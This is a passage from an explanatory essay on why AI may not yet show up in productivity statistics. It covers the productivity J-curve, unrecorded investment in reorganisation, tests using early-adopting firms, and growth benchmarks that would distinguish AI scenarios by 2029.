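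A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who each make one product a day. Five of them stop making products and spend a year redesigning the work, so output falls to 95 products a day and measured productivity drops by 5 per cent. Statisticians don't count the redesign as output, though they would have counted an office if the five had built one instead. The next year all 100 go back to production, and the new methods let them make 110 products a day. Measured productivity rises by nearly 16 per cent, but the real improvement is at most 10 per cent, because the firm is also using the unrecorded asset that the five workers created.

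According to Syverson, the early period can last well over a decade for some technologies, and the accumulated error can exceed 10 per cent. So slow productivity growth now doesn't prove that AI is useless. But people could use this argument to explain away almost any disappointing result unless someone specifies what evidence would count against it.

The dip requires real spending by firms. For unrecorded investment to hide one percentage point of growth for a year, it would have to rise by about 1 per cent of output, or $310 billion. Hiding another point the next year would take a further increase of the same size. Researchers should be able to see increases that large in payrolls, training budgets and the way managers spend their time. So far, executives spend little time using AI themselves, and Mint concludes that reorganisation has barely begun. If so, hidden investment can't explain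 much of the missing growth, and the gains from AI are either still to come or small.

Firms that finished reorganising early provide a better test, because they should get past the dip in productivity years before the national figures do. If companies that rebuilt their work around AI were still no more productive than similar companies several years later, that would be strong evidence against the J-curve, particularly since early adopters tend to be well managed anyway. Repeating Syverson's comparison of industries would also help, because the link with AI use should become stronger over time.

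Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that "false hopes" could also explain slow growth. People once expected nuclear power to be too cheap to meter, and supersonic airliners no longer fly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues thought it much too early to dismiss AI as another false hope, but that was nearly ten years ago, and each year of wide use without a clear gain makes that explanation more plausible. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* cautions that today's language models are so new that any lasting effect would probably take years to appear in the data.

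The scenarios barely differ until the end of 2027. Korinek says in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the next year or two should show how quickly AI's abilities, use and benefits are growing. A recession or another shock could hide the early signs. But economic growth of about 2.4 per cent in 2029, in an otherwise normal economy, would fit the modest scenario and count heavily against the other two. Growth above 5 per cent would be hard to explain without AI unless the economy was recovering from a recession, since growth in 1999, the fastest year of the internet boom, was 4.7 per cent.
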